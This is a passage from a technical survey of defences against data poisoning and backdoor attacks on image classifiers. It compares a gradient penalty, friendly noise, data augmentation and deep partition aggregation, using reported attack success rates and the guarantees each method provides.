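In the linear theory, the penalty also affects the parameter shift. The derivative of $\nabla_xL$ with respect to the parameters is $M^\top$, the transpose of the mixed derivative. The curvature of the penalty therefore contains the term $\frac\kappa n\sum_iM_iM_i^\top$, which adds curvature to the training loss only in the directions in which perturbed inputs push the parameters, whereas a ridge penalty adds the same curvature in every direction. But the new penalty also depends on the training inputs, which gives the attacker another way to influence the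 gradient, so a smaller parameter shift isn't guaranteed.

Granziol tested the method on backdoor attacks that used a small L-shaped mark as the trigger and gave the poisoned images a wrong label. The table shows results with 2% of the training data poisoned and random cropping and flipping applied.

| Penalty strength $\kappa$ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
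|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack after 90 epochs, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest. Longer training restored 3.9 of those points, but also most of the attack's success. The evidence is mixed on Granziol's suggestion that longer training improves the trade-off. With the strongest penalty, 450 epochs gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as 90 epochs with the middle penalty. Elsewhere in the table, longer training raised accuracy by about 1.4 points for the same attack success.

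This result only partly applies to small perturbations with correct labels. The backdoor works only if a mark on a test image strongly changes the trained model's output, which the penalty directly discourages. An attack that leaves test inputs unaltered doesn't need that sensitivity, so the penalty can hinder it only by changing how training responds to the perturbed inputs. The backdoor success rates don't measure the size of that effect.

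A plain ridge penalty is even less reliable. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) reports that stronger ridge regularisation tended to make a backdoor more effective in a linear model with realistic settings. Similarly, a ridge penalty slightly increased the loss amplification in the earlier worked example.

### Noise and the sharp regions around poisons

To match a target's gradient, a perturbation with a small norm must greatly change a training image's parameter gradient. Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker must therefore find places where the loss changes abruptly with the input. They plotted the training loss around successful poisons and found narrow regions of high loss. Small changes to the poisoned images also caused large changes in the model's output.

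If this account is right, targeted attacks succeed partly in places where the linear theory is least accurate, because $M$ changes quickly there. But a large, steady $M$ would also help the attacker, and the plots don't show how much of the change in gradient a linear formula would have captured.

Their defence adds two kinds of noise to every training image. The first is a "friendly" perturbation, which is chosen after five epochs and then stays fixed. The defence searches for the largest perturbation, up to 16 intensity levels per pixel value, that barely changes the model's output. The second is random noise of similar size, drawn afresh at every training step. In the linear theory, random noise replaces $M$ at a single point with its average over a neighbourhood, so a large value of $M$ confined to a narrow region has little effect.

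They tested the defence on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, in which gradient matching had perturbed 1% of the images within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 16.

| Training method | Attack success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 93.5% | – |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 92.0% | 2 h 37 min |
| Training against newly made poisons | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
| Clipped and noisy gradients | 5% | 75.7% | 38 min |
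| Friendly noise only | 10% | 91.7% | 37 min |
| Friendly and random noise | 0% | 91.5% | 37 min |

With only 20 trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. It is also unclear whether the friendly noise is necessary, because uniform random noise alone, of up to 32 levels, also reduced the attack's success to 0%, with an accuracy of 91.6%. Accuracy was about 2 points lower with other random distributions of that size.

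Random noise works well against gradient matching but did almost nothing against most of the average-loss attacks that Tao and colleagues tested. The two sets of experiments used different noise levels, but the attacks also work differently. Gradient matching relies on a precise perturbation of each image, which noise disrupts. A pattern shared by thousands of images survives because the noise averages out across them.

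The defence was weaker in other settings. When the victim trained only the last layer of a known network, the defence reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 35%, but it also reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 79.4%. It reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent from 83% to 22%.

Liu and colleagues argue that there are too many possible noise patterns for an attacker to prepare for the defence. But an attacker only needs perturbations that work on average over random samples of the noise. Geiping and colleagues used the same idea to overcome random cropping and flipping. When Liu and colleagues added samples of the noise while crafting perturbations with the Sleeper Agent attack, its success rate against the defence rose to 31%. The increase is within the margin of error, but they didn't try the same adaptation with gradient matching.

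Data augmentation alone gives less protection. Strong augmentation reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate from 83% to 70%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In Granziol's experiments, ordinary cropping and flipping helped against backdoors only when combined with the gradient penalty.

### What each guarantee covers

No one has proven a limit on the damage to a neural network trained with friendly noise, augmentation or the gradient penalty, so the evidence for these methods covers only the attacks researchers have tried. The theorem of Tao and colleagues covers every attack within the radius and applies to a training method, whatever the random seed. But it limits only the average loss, and the limit may be high. Abstract Gradient Training can certify individual predictions, but only for one training run, so the owner must repeat the calculation after retraining.

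Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, guarantees individual predictions by changing the training method. The defender splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Each altered sample can change only one vote. If the winning class leads by 200 votes, an attacker who alters 99 samples can't overturn the result. Sosnin and colleagues compared it with their own method, Abstract Gradient Training, on handwritten digits with flipped labels. Deep partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every setting, but its 3,000 models took about 20 hours to train, while Sosnin and colleagues report that Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

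The voting guarantee depends on the number of altered samples but not on the size of the changes. If an attacker can change every image by even one intensity level, every vote could be affected and the guarantee no longer holds. Abstract Gradient Training and the adversarial-training theorem both give bounds against this attacker, because their bounds shrink with the perturbation radius.
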